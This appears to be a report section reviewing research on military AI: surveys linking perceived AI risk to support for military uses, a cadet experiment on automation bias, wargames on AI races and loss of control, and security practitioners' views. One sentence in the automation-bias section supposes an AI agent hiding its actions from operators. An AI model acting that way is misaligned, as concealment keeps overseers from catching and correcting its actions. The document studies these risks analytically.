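People who think AI is dangerous do not necessarily want armed forces to use it less. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analyses a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, ranging from satellite image analysis to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also said how far they agreed that AI threatens jobs, elections, people's control over their own lives and human survival.

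The researchers had predicted that people who saw more risk would support military AI less, but found the opposite. Each extra point on the seven-point risk scale was associated with 0.10 points more support, after allowing for other attitudes. A person at the top of the scale would therefore support military AI about 0.6 points more than an otherwise similar person at the bottom. This difference is small compared with the corresponding gap of 2.7 points between people who saw the most and the least benefit in AI.

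Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations. People who think AI is powerful enough to be dangerous may want their own country to have it before a rival does. Alternatively, the risk questions may partly measure how important people think AI is, whether its effects are good or bad. A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations. The first closely matches the Pentagon's argument against "unilateral disarmament", but the respondents were members of the public.

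In every country, these respondents were least supportive of the autonomous system that destroyed enemy units, although its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom.

Security practitioners seem to draw more cautious conclusions from rivalry between countries. Fifty-four percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on weapons that use AI.

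### How cadets treat advice from a machine

An operator who trusts an AI system too much will be slow to notice when it fails. Psychologists call this excessive trust automation bias, and the opposite error, rejecting a machine's good advice, is algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give an example of algorithm aversion from 1988, when the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

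Their experiment tested for both errors. Each cadet looked briefly at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most trials the cadet then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in training. Horowitz and Kahn had given the same test to the public in 2022.

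On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed the AI 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill in practice rounds. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when they believed the source had been thoroughly tested, but this belief made almost no difference to the public.

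Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may have taught cadets to check a machine, but they acknowledge that their experiment cannot prove it. The public group took the test before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets took it more than two years after the release. Cadets were also much better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against the public group's 52 percent, which is close to guessing between two answers. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but the study still compares two existing groups, so it cannot isolate the effect of training.

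The result for algorithm aversion is weaker. The researchers report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this is little evidence of distrust, because many of these appear not to have been rejections. The 236 cadets each did five easy trials, and about 44 percent of trials came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 trials with advice. The analysis used 516, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, leaving nothing to change.

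Better AI could make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a system is right for months before a rare failure, its operators have less and less reason to check it. The experiment did not test failures to act when a machine gives no warning, or loss of control. A cadet who catches a misidentified aircraft might still miss an AI agent that was hiding its actions.

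Individual soldiers' caution also makes little difference if their orders don't let them act on it. Kahn and colleagues point out that commanders could write procedures requiring soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. The error would then start with the senior officers who approved the procedures.

### What wargames change in their players

Wargame players must make decisions and face the consequences, which may make a remote danger easier to take seriously. Organisers often hope to change players' beliefs, but they seldom design games to measure any change.

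*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the decisions of people and language models in the same crisis game. The 214 human players came from military, intelligence, government and academic backgrounds and worked in 48 teams. The teams advised the president during a fictional confrontation between the United States and China in 2026, and set the rules for using a new weapon that relied on AI. The comparison can show where people and models choose differently in a crisis, but not whether the game made its players more worried about AI. Because the members of each team decided together, the study has 48 sets of human decisions, not 214.

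*Intelligence Rising*, a game about countries and companies racing to build advanced AI, is closer to the subject of loss of control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. These players had probably heard the arguments before, so their reactions are a poor guide to how a brigade commander would respond.

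Field asked AI specialists for their opinions, randomly assigned each of them to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article, and then repeated the questions. Researchers could run a good test with officers by using the same method, randomly assigning them to a game in which their own AI system gets out of control or to one in which only the enemy's AI causes trouble.

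The number of officers needed is manageable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of officers would rank loss of control among their top three threats after the ordinary game and 50 percent after the other. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

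officers. That is 18 games of ten players in total, or somewhat more because people in the same game influence each other. Three facilitators ran more than twice as many games of *Intelligence Rising* in under four years.

The researchers would also need to question the officers again some months later. No published study seems to have done this for a game about AI, so it is not known whether any change in belief lasts. In past cases, such changes seem to have lasted longer when they led to something permanent, such as the joint task force that followed Eligible Receiver. Officers change jobs every few years, and those who were persuaded take the lesson with them. The US Navy avoided this problem between the world wars by repeating its carrier games, so that new officers learned what earlier ones had.

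### Private concern and public conduct

Almost all the practitioners (96 percent) wanted only humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as the American government has promised. On other subjects they were more cautious than the Pentagon. About three quarters rated testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic risk, while the Pentagon has cut its independent testing office. Small majorities wanted to prohibit AI from killing without human authorisation (56 percent) and from taking part in mass surveillance (52 percent). The Pentagon refused to accept two similar limits from Anthropic.

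They were also less committed to speed than the Pentagon, whose strategy of January 2026 clearly favours it. When the institute asked them to weigh fast development against safety, 32 percent favoured safety, 29 percent speed and 38 percent a balance.

The respondents were more concerned in private than the Pentagon's public conduct suggests, but this may not be true of the armed forces as a whole. More than half of the respondents had never worked at the Defense Department, and a retired diplomat's caution is poor evidence of what generals think. The cadets' answers suggest that some future officers are wary of AI, but cadets do not make policy.

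People can also worry about AI without wanting their government to put it first. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to lead to human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. When security practitioners were asked for the three greatest threats that AI poses to the United States, 72 percent included misuse by adversaries and 39 percent included humans gradually handing over control to AI. A defence department with exactly these priorities would still spend most of its effort on rivals.

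The practitioners mostly blamed institutions for the gap. They most often named the speed of response (59 percent) and laws and regulations (48 percent) as weaknesses in the country's defences against AI threats. In their written answers, several said no procedure existed for acting on a warning sign. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." After Eligible Receiver, John Hamre had the authority to fill a similar gap by creating a new unit. Because the answers are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the worried practitioners has similar authority over military AI today.
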